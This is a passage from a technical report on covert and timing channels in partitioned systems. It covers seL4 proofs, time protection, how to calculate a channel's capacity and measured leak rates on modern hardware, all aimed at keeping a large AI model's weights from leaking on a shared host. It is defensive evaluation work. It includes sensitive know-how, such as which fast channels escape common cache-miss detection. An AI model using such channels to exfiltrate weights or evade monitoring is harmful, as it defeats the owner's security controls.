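The last restriction matters most for an AI host. Graphics processors and other accelerators normally read and write main memory directly, and the 2013 proof does not cover a machine that uses them that way. Murray and colleagues expected that an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach, might let them relax this restriction later.

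The proof also assumes that the compiler and linker translate the C correctly, that 450 lines of assembly code meet their specification, that the start-up code initialises the system properly, and that the processor behaves as modelled. An evaluator can examine these assumptions one at a time, which is less work than searching the kernel for channels from scratch.

Under these conditions, the proof excludes storage channels through memory, the modelled processor registers and the kernel's own data. It does not exclude timing channels, because the model measures time only in timer ticks. Murray and colleagues describe one such channel, in which a program makes a kernel call just before its turn ends and the next partition starts slightly late. Shared caches create another. Murray and colleagues argue that ordinary modern hardware cannot fully prevent timing channels and that the realistic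 aim is to reduce their capacity. Proofs that do cover timing, such as the work of Buckley and colleagues, need a model of the hardware that affects it.

### Tools that search processors automatically

Processor manuals describe what instructions do but leave out much of the internal machinery that determines how long the instructions take. Researchers have therefore built tools to study this machinery by running experiments on the processor.

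*Osiris* (2021), an early example, searched for timing leaks by testing instructions automatically. It found four new leaks on Intel and AMD processors, although it tested only single instructions. One leak gave a covert channel of 95.2 bits per second between virtual machines on Amazon's cloud. The channel did not use the memory system, so an analyst who had listed only caches and memory would have missed it.

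*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that tests real processors for noninterference. The tool, an extension of the open-source program Revizor, generates random code for a victim and an attacker, such as two virtual machines. It runs the code repeatedly, changing the victim's data but not the attacker's, and measures the traces left in the cache. It reports a violation if the attacker's measurements vary with the victim's data in a way that a model of expected leaks does not predict.

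Measurements on real hardware also vary by chance, so the tool compares samples instead of single runs. It starts with 15 measurements for each input. When two samples differ, it takes larger ones, up to 320 measurements, and reports the difference only if it persists.

Oleksenko and colleagues tested six Intel and AMD processors for 88 machine-days, running almost 30 million programs. They found four new leaks and all six of the known types that could occur in their set-up, with only two false alarms. The most serious new leak, on an AMD Zen 4 processor, let one virtual machine read data that another had recently used. A second let an ordinary program read values that the operating system's kernel had recently written. AMD issued countermeasures for both. It does not plan to fix the other two, which expose information it does not consider sensitive. AMD had said in a white paper that its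 processors were not vulnerable to leaks of that type.

A leak reported by the tool is strong evidence that a channel exists, but a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that there is none. When the team repeated their successful searches with different random starting points, 4% of the runs missed the leak. The experiments also left out some known kinds of attack, such as those in which one program manipulates the processor's predictions about another.

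The model of expected leaks creates another gap for covert channel analysis. Linux does not clear the caches when it returns from the kernel to an ordinary program, so the program may learn which memory addresses the kernel has just used. Oleksenko and colleagues count this as an expected leak and filter it out, which makes sense when looking for new processor flaws. But a deliberate sender can signal through this leak by choosing which addresses to use, so a processor could pass every test and still have a covert channel through its cache.

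*Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's circuit design satisfies a leakage contract, which is a statement of what the processor's timing may reveal. Earlier researchers had checked designs against similar contracts using model checkers, programs that explore a design's possible states. A proof of this kind covers all programs, including those that a random test would never generate, and it can support proofs about the software that runs on the processor. But it requires the circuit design, which makers of commercial server processors rarely publish. An evaluator also has to read the contract closely, because a cooperating sender can use any leak the contract permits.

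### Shared resources missing from the analysis

All these methods depend on an account of what the partitions share, whether it is the rows of a matrix, the variables in a specification or the measurements a tool takes. None of them can show that the account is complete. An engineer writing on Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, recalls realising that any dynamically shared resource is a channel, because one program may have to wait, or get a different result, depending on what another does. By that reasoning, a complete account would have to include every such resource.

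Even a machine-checked proof can miss a channel that its model leaves out. Murray and colleagues describe a hypothetical version of seL4 for a new processor with extra registers, small storage locations that programs can use directly. If the kernel never read these registers and did not clear them when switching partitions, one partition could leave data there for the next. The proof might still hold, because its model would not include the registers.

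This kind of omission is easy to make on an AI host, because its accelerators, network cards and power controls all have internal state that their makers may not document. The evaluator should ask for an inventory of the hardware the partitions share and compare it with the matrix or model used in the search. If a component appears only in the inventory, the search did not cover channels through it. The owner can have that component analysed, give each partition its own, or assume that it leaks.

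## How is the capacity of a covert channel calculated?

The standard method for calculating a covert channel's capacity is to describe the channel as a set of states, note how long each signal takes, and count how many different messages fit into a given time. Millen applied this method to covert channels in 1989, and Gligor tells developers to use it wherever they can. It uses the definition of capacity from Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which includes the telegraph as an example.

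### Counting the messages that fit

Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly time t to send. If eight messages fit, the receiver learns which of the eight the sender chose, which is worth log2 8 = 3 bits. The capacity is the number of bits per unit of time as t grows without limit:

C = lim log2 N(t) / t.

Take a channel with two signals, a 0 that takes 10 milliseconds and a 1 that takes 20, which the sender may use in any order. Three messages fit into 30 milliseconds: 000, 01 and 10. For longer times there is no need to list them. Every message ends in a 0 or a 1, and the part before the last signal is a shorter message, so

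N(t) = N(t − 10) + N(t − 20).

| Time available | Messages that fit | Bits | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 3 | 1.58 | 52.8 |
| 50 ms | 8 | 3.00 | 60.0 |
| 100 ms | 89 | 6.48 | 64.8 |
| 1 second | 5.7 × 10^20 | 68.96 | 69.0 |

The rate in the last column levels off because, over long times, N(t) grows by the same factor x every millisecond. Replacing N(t) with A·x^t, where A is a constant, and dividing both sides by A·x^t gives

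1 = x^−10 + x^−20.

Substituting y = x^−10 into x^−10 + x^−20 = 1 gives y + y² = 1, so y = 0.618. The capacity is log2 x = 0.0694 bits per millisecond, or 69.4 bits per second.

If the sender used 0s and 1s equally often, each signal would carry one bit and take 15 milliseconds on average, for a rate of 66.7 bits per second. The sender can exceed this rate by sending 0s, the quicker signal, more often. At capacity, 62% of the signals are 0s. Each signal then carries only 0.96 bits on average but takes 13.8 milliseconds, which raises the rate to 69.4 bits per second. The equal-use rate is therefore not a safe upper limit.

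### Two states and a determinant

In most real channels, the time a signal takes depends on the signal before it. To signal "full", a sender has to fill the shared table of connections, unless the previous signal left it full. The analyst therefore needs two states, "full" and "not full", and four durations, one for each combination of previous and current state.

Gligor works through a channel of this kind in Secure Xenix, running on an IBM PS/2. The kernel kept a table of file records, called inodes. The receiver read a 1 if the table was full and a 0 if it was not. Opening a file took 12 milliseconds, closing one took 0.2 milliseconds, and each signal needed two switches between programs, which took 3 milliseconds each.

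| Table before the signal | Time to send a 1 (table ends full) | Time to send a 0 (table ends not full) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 18.0 ms | 18.4 ms |
| Not full | 30.0 ms | 18.2 ms |

The slowest case takes 30 milliseconds because the sender opens a file to fill the table, the receiver then tries to open another and fails, and the two switches add 6 milliseconds.

There is now one counting equation for each state. Let N0(t) count the messages that start with the table full, and N1(t) those that start with it not full:

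N0(t) = N0(t − 18) + N1(t − 18.4)

N1(t) = N0(t − 30) + N1(t − 18.2)

Both counts grow by the same factor x per millisecond, so the analyst substitutes A0·x^t and A1·x^t and moves everything to one side:

(x^−18 − 1)·A0 + x^−18.4·A1 = 0

x^−30·A0 + (x^−18.2 − 1)·A1 = 0

These equations have a solution other than A0 = A1 = 0 only if their determinant is zero:

(x^−18 − 1)(x^−18.2 − 1) − x^−48.4 = 0.

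The largest root is about x = 1.0336, which gives a capacity of 47.6 bits per second. Shannon proved that the same procedure works for any finite number of states. Each extra state adds a row and a column to the determinant, and a computer can find the root numerically.

### The informal formula and where it goes wrong

Gligor also gives a shortcut that needs only averages:

B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs).

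Here b is the number of bits per signal, usually 1. Ts is the average time the sender needs to set the variable, Tr is the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next signal, and Tcs is the time for one switch between programs. The formula assumes that 0s and 1s are equally common. For the inode table, the three terms are 12.1, 3.05 and 6 milliseconds. The result is 47.3 bits per second, less than 1% below the exact figure.

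The informal formula is less accurate for a second Secure Xenix channel, in which the receiver tries to remove a directory and fails if the sender has put a file in it. A successful removal took 180 milliseconds and a failed one took 3,020. The informal formula, which assumes an equal mix of the two signals, gives 0.572 bits per second. The guide prints 0.512 for Millen's method, which must be an error, because that method finds the maximum rate over all mixes and so cannot give less than the rate for an equal mix. The root printed beside it, x = 1.00051598, gives 0.744 bits per second, 30% more than the informal estimate.

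Gligor reports that the two methods differed by at most 20% on Secure Xenix when 0s and 1s took similar times, but warns that the gap can widen after a developer adds delays to only some of the calls. Developers have good reason to do this, since delaying only the error path hardly slows legitimate programs. If a developer delays the 1 in the first example so that it takes one second and leaves the 0 at 10 milliseconds, the informal formula gives 2.0 bits per second. The true capacity is 4.9 bits per second, because the sender can use 1s for only about 3% of the message. An evaluator should therefore ask which method the developer used to show that a delay works.

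Some channels need more than two states. The running connection number described earlier can rise by any amount between two of the receiver's readings, so a single reading can carry several bits. Shieh (1999), in *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, analysed a similar counter, the number that Unix gives each new process. Sending n bits at once may take up to 2^n − 1 steps of the counter, but the sender and receiver spend time on the switches and the reading only once.

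The gain from sending several bits per reading depends on how the fixed time compares with the time for one step. By Shieh's formula, if the fixed time is 50 times as long as a step, the best choice is about 5 bits per reading, which makes the channel 3.1 times as fast as sending one bit per reading. If it is 500 times as long, the best choice is 7 bits and the channel is 5.6 times as fast. The real gain is larger, because the formula counts every message as taking as long as the longest one. An analyst who treats a counter as a yes-or-no signal can therefore underestimate its capacity several times over.

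### Noise slows a channel without closing it

So far the receiver has read every signal correctly. On a busy machine, other programs use the same resource and cause errors. The simplest model is the binary symmetric channel, in which each bit has the same probability f of arriving flipped, whether it is a 0 or a 1. Its capacity per use is 1 − H2(f), where

H2(f) = f·log2(1/f) + (1 − f)·log2(1/(1 − f)).

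H2(f) measures how unsure the receiver remains about each bit. At a 10% error rate it is 0.47, so the capacity is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per use. The capacity is below 0.9 because the receiver does not know which tenth of the bits are wrong, so the sender must use part of the message for error correction.

| Bits that arrive flipped | Capacity per use | Capacity at 100 uses per second |
|---|---|---|
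| 0% | 1 bit | 100 bits per second |
| 1% | 0.92 | 92 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 53 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 19 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 3 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The capacity reaches zero only at an error rate of 50%, when the bits received are unrelated to the bits sent. At any lower error rate, a message can get through. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* starts with a crude remedy, sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote. This cuts a 10% error rate to about 3%, at a third of the speed. Reaching one error in 10^15 bits this way would take about 60 repetitions. Better codes need far less redundancy, and Shannon proved that codes with arbitrarily low error rates exist at any rate below the capacity.

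*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) accounts for both noise and unequal signal times by dividing the average information that gets through per signal by the average time per signal. The capacity is the largest value this ratio can reach with any mix of signals. In the first example, which has no noise, the formula gives 0.96 bits over 13.8 milliseconds, the same 69.4 bits per second as before. A defender can lower the capacity in two ways, by adding noise or by making the signals take longer, but both can also slow legitimate programs.

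A defender should be careful about relying on noise from other users to limit a covert channel. Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* describes a machine that stores one bit, which any of three users can flip. One user is the sender and another is the receiver. If the third flips the bit unpredictably, so that odd and even numbers of flips are equally likely, the receiver learns nothing about the sender and the capacity is zero. If the receiver controls the third user, or knows how many times that user flipped the bit, the receiver can correct for the flips and gets one full bit each time. The machine's design alone therefore does not determine the capacity.

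Millen proved that if the sender does not interfere with the receiver, no information flows between them, provided that the sender's inputs are independent of everyone else's. The converse is false, as the one-bit machine shows. It fails the noninterference test even when the third user's flips reduce the channel's capacity to zero, because the test does not account for noise.

### Why estimates assume perfect conditions, and how tests check them

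Capacity estimates assume a noiseless, otherwise idle machine and synchronisation without overhead. Real conditions are usually worse for the attacker. Gligor cites an analysis in which other programs cut the capacity of typical channels by up to about 75%, but this reduction depends on the machine and its load, and a patient attacker can wait until the machine is quiet. The analyst also cannot know the overhead of synchronisation, because the sender and receiver choose their method privately. Each assumption can only raise the estimate, so the result can serve as an upper bound.

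The upper bound is only as accurate as the times used to calculate it. Asarin and Dima (2010) point out that the first finite-state model of covert channels assumes the time needed to send a bit is known, without discussing how hard it is to work out. In practice an analyst has to measure it, and can easily measure the wrong thing. The analyst should use the fastest calls that can carry the signal, which are not always the fastest versions of those calls. Shieh gives the example of a Unix call that took 0.4 milliseconds to enlarge a file and 420 to shrink one. Only shrinking frees disk space, so only the slower figure applies to a channel based on free space. Using the faster one would exaggerate the speed of that step about a thousandfold, and the owner might slow the whole system down to stop a channel that hardly works.

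Switching between programs is also hard to time, because each switch changes the conditions for the next. Gligor suggests repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times on a nearly idle machine and keeping the lowest value. The results also depend on the processor, the caches and the amount of memory, since a machine short of memory spends time moving data to and from disk. Figures from a small test machine may therefore be too low for the owner's server.

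The developer tests the countermeasures by running a channel and timing it. A test can also determine whether a potential channel is real. In Shieh's experiments, the measured rates were lower than the estimates because other users loaded the system and unrelated programs added noise. Some channels had no measurable rate because using up the resource slowed the machine so much that no bit could get through within a second. For those, Shieh timed a single attempt from the first call to the error message and used that time to set an upper bound on the rate.

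A test gives a lower bound on the capacity, and an estimate gives an upper bound. The channel can carry at least the measured rate, but a more skilful team might achieve a higher one. If the measured rate is higher than the estimate, the analyst has left something out of the model. A measured rate far below the estimate is harder to interpret, because the test program may have been poor. Replacing the estimate with the lower figure without finding out why they differ would be a mistake.

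### Aggregation

Several covert channels can be used together, in series or in parallel, which is called aggregation. The old US criteria did not require analysts to count this combined use.

When variables are aggregated in series, the sender sets several of them before handing over to the receiver, so one pair of switches serves several bits. Gligor approximates this by setting the switching time to zero. This raises the informal estimate for the inode table from 47.3 to 66 bits per second. It barely changes the estimate for the directory channel, because 6 milliseconds of switching is very little compared with calls that take up to three seconds. Aggregation in series matters most for fast channels, where switching takes up much of the time.

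When several senders and receivers run in parallel on different processors, the analyst adds up their capacities. Under the Defense Department's guideline, 100 bits per second is too fast. Ten channels of 66 bits per second would each fall below that rate, but together they would carry 660 bits per second. Gligor notes that analysing channels one by one is not enough to find the maximum capacity when programs can arrange to run at the same time. Capacities also add up across separate machines, which is important for a model that runs on many of them.

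Adding the capacities of individual variables can also overstate the total. Shieh describes a Unix call for creating files that checks three shared variables in turn and stops at the first failure. A failure at the first check reveals nothing about the other two. The receiver can see only four outcomes (a failure at one of the three checks, or success), so one call carries 2 bits, whereas three independent variables would carry 3. With N variables checked this way, one call carries log2(N + 1) bits.

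The sum is still a sensible starting point for an evaluator because it errs on the safe side. A more ambitious approach is to calculate the most information that could leave the system by all routes at once. Browne's *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis* calls a set of channels "complete" if together they can produce that maximum flow. This would also help reveal missing channels, because a set that falls short of the maximum must have left out at least one.

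### Transient channels and what one figure hides

A transient channel carries a fixed amount of data and then stops. Its capacity under the formula is zero, because a fixed number of bits divided by an ever longer time approaches zero. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a channel that delivers 100 bits perfectly in its first instant and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, though 100 bits may be enough to steal a short secret.

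Gligor says that transient channels might seem irrelevant for this reason, but that analysts must deal with any that can leak a large volume of data. For such a channel, it is useful to know how many bits it can leak in total and what makes it available again. Suppose a flaw lets one gigabyte escape each time a host restarts. One restart would leak 0.2% of the 500-gigabyte model, but 500 restarts could leak all of it. At one restart a day, that would take 500 days, well within the two years for which the weights stay useful. A channel that restarts like this has an ordinary capacity, equal to the amount leaked per restart divided by the time between restarts.

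A channel's capacity also doesn't measure how hard the channel is to use. Gligor puts channels based on processor scheduling at 5 to 300 bits per second on fast workstations of the time, far above the directory channel's rate of less than one bit per second. Yet Gligor thinks attackers were much less likely to use the scheduling channels, because attackers could not control the scheduler and background programs added noise. The directory channel is free of noise and needs no special conditions, but the lack of noise also makes its use easier to spot in an audit, which may deter an attacker. An accreditor who ranked these channels by capacity alone might spend most of the effort on the scheduling channels, even though attackers were less likely to use them.

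## How much can timing channels still carry on modern processors?

Timing channels on unprotected modern processors can carry from a few hundred to almost three million bits per second, compared with about 48 for the file-table channel in Secure Xenix. The slower channels are between partitions that take turns on one processor core, where the receiver gets only a few bits at each switch. Partitions that run at the same time, on different cores or on a processor and a graphics chip, can signal faster because they don't have to wait for a switch. In tests, researchers have closed nearly all the channels they measured between partitions that take turns on a core, but the same methods do not stop partitions from signalling through a bus that they use simultaneously.

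### How one partition changes another's timing

Like caches, which hold both instructions and data, the branch predictor and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) make a processor's speed depend on what ran recently. The branch predictor records which way a program's decisions went, so the processor can start early on the likely next step. The TLB stores recent conversions from the addresses programs use to physical ones. All three have little room, so each program leaves traces by displacing the previous program's entries.

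These traces remain after the sender stops running, so a channel that uses them works even if the two partitions never run at the same time. A bus keeps no such traces, but its bandwidth is limited, so heavy use by one core slows down the others. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) notes that a sender and receiver can so far use this effect only while both are running.

### Time protection in seL4

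Operating systems have long stopped programs from reading each other's memory. Ge and colleagues argue that they should also stop programs from affecting each other's timing, and built an experimental version of seL4 to do so. Their design has five requirements:

- The kernel clears the traces inside a core whenever the core switches to another partition.
- Each partition has its own copy of the kernel.
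- The kernel uses any data that the copies still share in a way that does not depend on what the partitions did.
- Clearing a core always takes as long as it would in the worst case.
- Apart from the timer, no interrupt meant for one partition can arrive during another's turn.

The kernel divides the larger caches outside the core between partitions instead of clearing them, because clearing takes too long and does not help if another core is using the cache at the same time. It does this with a technique called cache colouring. The physical address of a block of memory determines which places in the cache it can occupy. Because the kernel decides which physical memory each partition gets, it can ensure that data from different partitions never occupy the same places.

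The number of separate shares, or colours, in a cache is its size divided by the page size and by the number of places where each block can be stored. With the usual 4-kilobyte pages, the 256-kilobyte second-level cache in the x86 test machine, which has eight places for each block, has 256 / (4 × 8) = 8 colours. The 32-kilobyte first-level cache also has eight places for each block, so it has only one colour. It can't be divided, so the kernel has to clear it.

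Colouring the partitions' memory does not by itself close the cache channel, because the kernel's own code also occupies the cache. In one test on x86, the sender signalled through its choice of kernel calls, and the receiver looked for the traces these calls left in the cache. The channel carried 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second, even though the partitions' memory was fully separated.

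Giving each partition its own kernel reduced this to 0.6 thousandths of a bit per use, or about 0.3 bits per second at the same number of uses per second. Ge and colleagues treat anything below a thousandth of a bit per use as closed or negligible. That threshold is reasonable for a large secret, but under the old Defense Department guideline, developers should still be able to audit a channel that carries 0.3 bits per second.

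Clearing a cache can also create a channel. The processor first has to write any changed data back to memory, which takes longer if the previous partition changed a lot. The next partition can learn something from how late its turn starts. On the Arm test machine, this channel carried 1.4 bits per switch. The kernel closes it by waiting until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next partition. In the tests, the fixed time was 58.8 microseconds on x86 and 62.5 on Arm.

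### Capacities before and after

Ge and colleagues measured each channel by its mutual information, the average number of bits the receiver learns from one signal. Because random variation can make a channel appear where there is none, they shuffled the results 100 times to break any link between what was sent and what was received, then used the shuffled data to set a noise limit. Only a measurement above this limit is evidence of a leak.

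The table below gives their results, in thousandths of a bit per use, for partitions that take turns on one core. The noise limit is in brackets.

| Component | x86, unprotected | x86, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |
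| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch predictor: jump targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch predictor: past decisions | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |

On Arm, every protected channel is at or below its noise limit. On x86, the second-level cache still leaks about 2% of what it did before. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the prefetcher, which guesses what data a program will need and fetches it early. The kernel has no command to reset the prefetcher, and turning it off reduced the leak from 50.5 to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still above that test's noise limit of 4.1.

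A result below the noise limit does not prove that a channel is closed. The Arm figure for jump targets is higher with protection (62.2) than without it (7.5) only because the measurement with protection was much noisier. That much noise could make a leak as small as the original one hard to detect.

Colouring also protects partitions on different cores from each other, at least within the cache. In another test, a program on one x86 core monitored the cache while a program on another core decrypted a file. The first program could detect the pattern of operations that revealed the secret key, but colouring hid all of the other program's cache activity from it.

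The effect on performance was modest. Switching partitions on x86 took about 30 microseconds instead of less than one, whereas clearing every cache would have taken 271 microseconds. With turns of 10 milliseconds and half the cache each, the x86 benchmark programs ran 0.1% and 5.5% slower. On Arm, one program ran 0.3% slower. Another ran 2% faster because the hostile program running beside it could no longer displace its data from the cache. These benchmarks used about 220 megabytes of memory, so they are a poor guide to the slowdown for a program that constantly reads a 500-gigabyte model.

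### An instruction that clears the core

Some of the remaining leaks on x86 exist because the processor lacks commands the kernel needs. The test machine had no usable command to clear only the first-level caches, so the kernel had to fill them with its own data. This works only if the processor replaces old entries in the expected order, and Intel does not document that order.

In *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues added the missing command to Ariane, a processor core whose design is public. Ariane uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may extend. The researchers ran the core on a reprogrammable chip at 50 megahertz. Without protection, the five channels they measured carried between 0.4 and 3.8 bits per use.

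Wistoff and colleagues also converted this to bits per second. If two partitions alternate in turns of one millisecond, each runs 500 times a second, so the data cache's 1.67 bits per use amount to 833 bits per second. This is a lower bound, because the receiver measured only the total amount of its data that the sender had displaced, and they say a more sophisticated code could be significantly faster. If a sender could signal one bit through each of the cache's 256 sections in every turn, the cache would carry 128,000 bits per second. The 833 figure is therefore unsuitable as a worst-case estimate.

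On this core, filling the cache with the kernel's own data twice per switch removed only about 70% of the capacity of the data cache channel and took about 52,000 processor cycles, compared with 1,180 for an ordinary switch.

The new instruction, fence.t, took only about 320 extra cycles. Its first version marked every cache entry as empty, but the data cache still leaked 0.0104 bits per use, or about 5 bits per second with one-millisecond time slices. The leak came from parts that this version didn't reset, such as the circuit that chooses which entry to replace next. Once fence.t reset these too, the measurements showed no evidence of a leak in any of the five components.

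That experience suggests clearing everything rather than choosing components one at a time. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff and Schneider, 2022) found that the most effective of three versions of fence.t erased all the state in the core that the instruction set does not define. This version also made switches take the same time whatever had run before, and its overhead was about 2%.

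Ariane is a simple processor that runs instructions in order. Server processors reorder instructions to save time, which makes their internal state harder to clear. Each keeps a table of where it has put each program's working values. The table affects timing, so the kernel should clear it, but clearing it would also lose the values.

Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) solved this in *fence.t.s* by having software save the values to memory, clear the core and then reload the values. They tested the method on OpenC910, a commercial out-of-order core with a public design, and had to add only one simple instruction. The method eliminated the leaks they had measured through both first-level caches and the branch predictor, and it slowed benchmark programs by 1.0% on average.

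These results come from prototypes, so owners of ordinary servers cannot yet rely on them. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors Ge tested lacked commands to clear much of the state inside a core and hardware support for waiting until a fixed time. Sison's group now has both on Cheshire, a RISC-V platform based on Ariane. Cheshire also has a large shared cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and clear one part at a time.

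### What the timing proofs cover

The seL4 proof described earlier rules out storage channels but does not model the hardware that affects timing. Modelling that hardware exactly is impractical because manufacturers do not publish enough detail and the model would be too complicated to reason about.

Buckley and colleagues avoid this problem with a model that has only three parts: the state that the kernel clears at every switch, the state that it divides between partitions, and a clock. For each kernel step, the model lists every memory address that the step might access. The proof covers all possible sequences of reads and writes to those addresses, so nobody needs to know which sequence the processor actually uses.

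A computer-checked proof shows that one partition's secrets never reach the hardware state that another can observe, provided that four conditions hold. The kernel must already keep partitions' data separate in the ordinary sense, touch only addresses in the current partition's share, and carry out each switch between partitions correctly. The hardware must clear and divide its state as described in the proof's model.

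In the earlier design, Ge and colleagues loaded the kernel's shared data into the cache before each switch to make sure it was always in the same state. Buckley and colleagues found that ordinary reads cannot guarantee this unless the kernel's designers know how the cache replaces old entries. They now think seL4 can avoid the problem by sharing almost nothing and always reading the remaining shared data in the same order.

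Nobody has yet proved that seL4 meets all the conditions. Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* (September 2026) that the proofs for the kernel's specification and for its C code were both still in progress. The original plan was to record addresses as the kernel touched them, but this changed the specification in more than 125 places and broke hundreds of existing proofs. The team is now trying to show that the kernel never holds a reference to anything outside a fixed set of addresses. Liang (2025) worked on extending the result to the C code in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*. The C code must not touch any address outside the partition either.

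The hardware needs its own proof, which the method in *Granite* might supply, but the usual leakage contract for encryption software would not be strict enough because it lets timing reveal which memory addresses a program uses. To support time protection, the proof would have to show that fence.t clears everything it should.

Buckley and colleagues also assume a single core and partitions that never communicate. The second assumption fails on the example machine, where the diagnostic tool may write reports to the network partition. If the two share a block of memory for these reports, the network partition changes what is in the cache when it reads one, and the tool can detect the change the next time it uses the block. The network partition can therefore send a signal back to the tool, even though data should only flow the other way.

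The kernel can prevent this by copying each report between separate blocks during a switch, but Sison gives an overhead of about 19 to 34% per page. Reserving cache colours for shared memory instead wastes space, because a typical Arm board has only 16 colours. Sison's group is now trying Cheshire's divisible cache, which lets the kernel clear only the shared part.

### Channels between programs that run at the same time

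The seL4 work leaves out channels through the memory bus. Ge and colleagues avoid them by assuming that only one partition runs at any moment, even on a machine with several cores. They think closing the bus channel is probably impossible on current hardware. Intel processors can limit how much memory traffic each core generates, but only approximately, which is not enough to stop a deliberate sender. Buckley and colleagues also leave out the memory controller, which handles requests from all the cores.

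An owner who follows this rule on a large server has to stop every core that serves the model whenever the diagnostic tool runs, which few AI companies would want to do. If both partitions keep running, the owner has to assume that they can communicate through the bus, whatever the kernel does about the caches. With hyperthreading, one core runs two programs at once, and they share so much hardware that the kernel cannot separate them. The kernel must therefore either turn hyperthreading off or give the whole core to one partition.

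Some recent measurements involve caches that partitions can use at the same time. On Apple's M1 chip, the processor and the graphics unit share a large cache. In *SLAC*, Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary program on the processor could detect which parts of this cache the graphics unit was using. A covert channel based on this carried 62,500 bits per second, or 400,000 when the receiver could also use the graphics unit to prepare the cache.

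The leak does not need a cooperating sender. Xu and colleagues recovered up to 94.8% of the keywords in users' inputs to small language models running on the graphics unit. They call for redesigning such shared caches. Large AI servers generally use separate accelerators with their own memory, so the M1 figures do not directly apply to them.

Features that improve performance can add new channels. Some cache designs compress data to save space, and decompressing it takes time. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) describes a channel that uses this delay to carry about 2.9 million bits per second, 13 times as fast as a standard cache channel in the same set-up. About 1% of the bits arrived wrong, and correcting them would reduce the speed by roughly 8%. At that rate, the channel could move the 500-gigabyte model from one partition to another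 in under three weeks.

The faster channel was also harder to detect by a common method, which counts how often programs fail to find their data in the cache. The compression channel caused 0.4 such misses per bit in the shared cache, while the standard one caused 52.8. Even at its much higher speed, the compression channel caused only about a tenth as many misses per second, so an owner who relies on this method could overlook it.

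*On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026) describes a channel between two cores that carries 5 bits in about 1,239 processor cycles, with an accuracy of up to 95.46%. The receiver needs a separate signal to know when to start and stop timing. A separation kernel already blocks some of these signals, such as changes to shared variables, but not all. The paper also cites speeds of 858,000, 966,000 and 1.41 million bits per second for three earlier covert channels.

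Links between accelerators can leak too. NVLink connects the graphics processors in many AI servers, and a model too large for one of them uses it constantly. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated covert channels over NVLink within one virtual machine, using both timing and the hardware's performance counters. It also found a leak between two virtual machines on the same server, clear enough to identify characters that the other machine was drawing in 3D. Colouring the processor's caches and clearing its cores do not prevent leaks over this link.

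### How far to trust the published rates

Researchers usually test these channels under favourable conditions and rarely in the same way. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer, 2026) reviewed 83 papers on attacks of this kind from 2014 to 2024. Among the papers to which each criterion applied, 37% did not test how well the attack worked under noise, and 17% tested this only in highly controlled or simplified settings. Two thirds of the papers that compared their results with earlier work did so unfairly, for example by comparing speeds measured on different hardware.

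Even the error rates are hard to compare, because some researchers count only flipped bits, while others also count lost or inserted bits. A channel with a 20% error rate may look faster than one that corrects its errors but deliver less information.

Rates outside the laboratory are not necessarily lower. Fayolle and colleagues cite a cache channel that carried tens of kilobytes per second in a realistic cloud setting, with error correction and no observable errors. Many of the laboratory figures also come from simple codes that an attacker could improve. The figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates of what an undefended machine allows.

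| Channel | Bits per second, undefended | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code in a cache, partitions taking turns | 395 | Laboratory: x86, one-millisecond turns |
| First-level data cache, partitions taking turns | 833 | Laboratory: RISC-V prototype at 50 megahertz, calculated for one-millisecond turns |
| Cache shared by processor and graphics unit | 62,500 to 400,000 | Laboratory: Apple M1 |
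| Standard cache channel, for comparison with the compressing cache | 220,200 | Laboratory |
| Cache that compresses data | 2,886,700 | Laboratory |
| Cache channel with error correction | Roughly 100,000 to 800,000 | Realistic cloud setting |
| Memory bus, partitions running at once | Not measured in the seL4 work | Ge and colleagues describe it as high-bandwidth |

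## Why would a slow channel matter less when the secret is a large model?

The undefended channels described above carry between a few hundred and almost three million bits per second. The danger of a given rate depends on how much data the thief needs and how long the data stay valuable. At one bit per second, a page of text can leak in an afternoon, but the 500-gigabyte model would take about 127,000 years. Size therefore protects the weights from slow channels but not from the fastest ones. For that reason, most attempts to use model size as a defense also limit how much data can leave the building.

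### Leak time and useful life

For any secret,

leak time = required bits / total rate.

The required bits are the least data that would give the thief what they want. The total rate is the combined speed of all the channels the thief can use. The theft fails if the leak time is longer than the secret's useful life.

The table compares a page of 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits, with the 500-gigabyte model, or 4 × 10^12 bits.

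| Total rate (bits per second) | Time to leak the page | Time to leak the model | Share of the model leaked in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 hours | 1.27 million years | 0.00016% |
| 1 | 4.4 hours | 127,000 years | 0.0016% |
| 100 | 2.7 minutes | 1,270 years | 0.16% |
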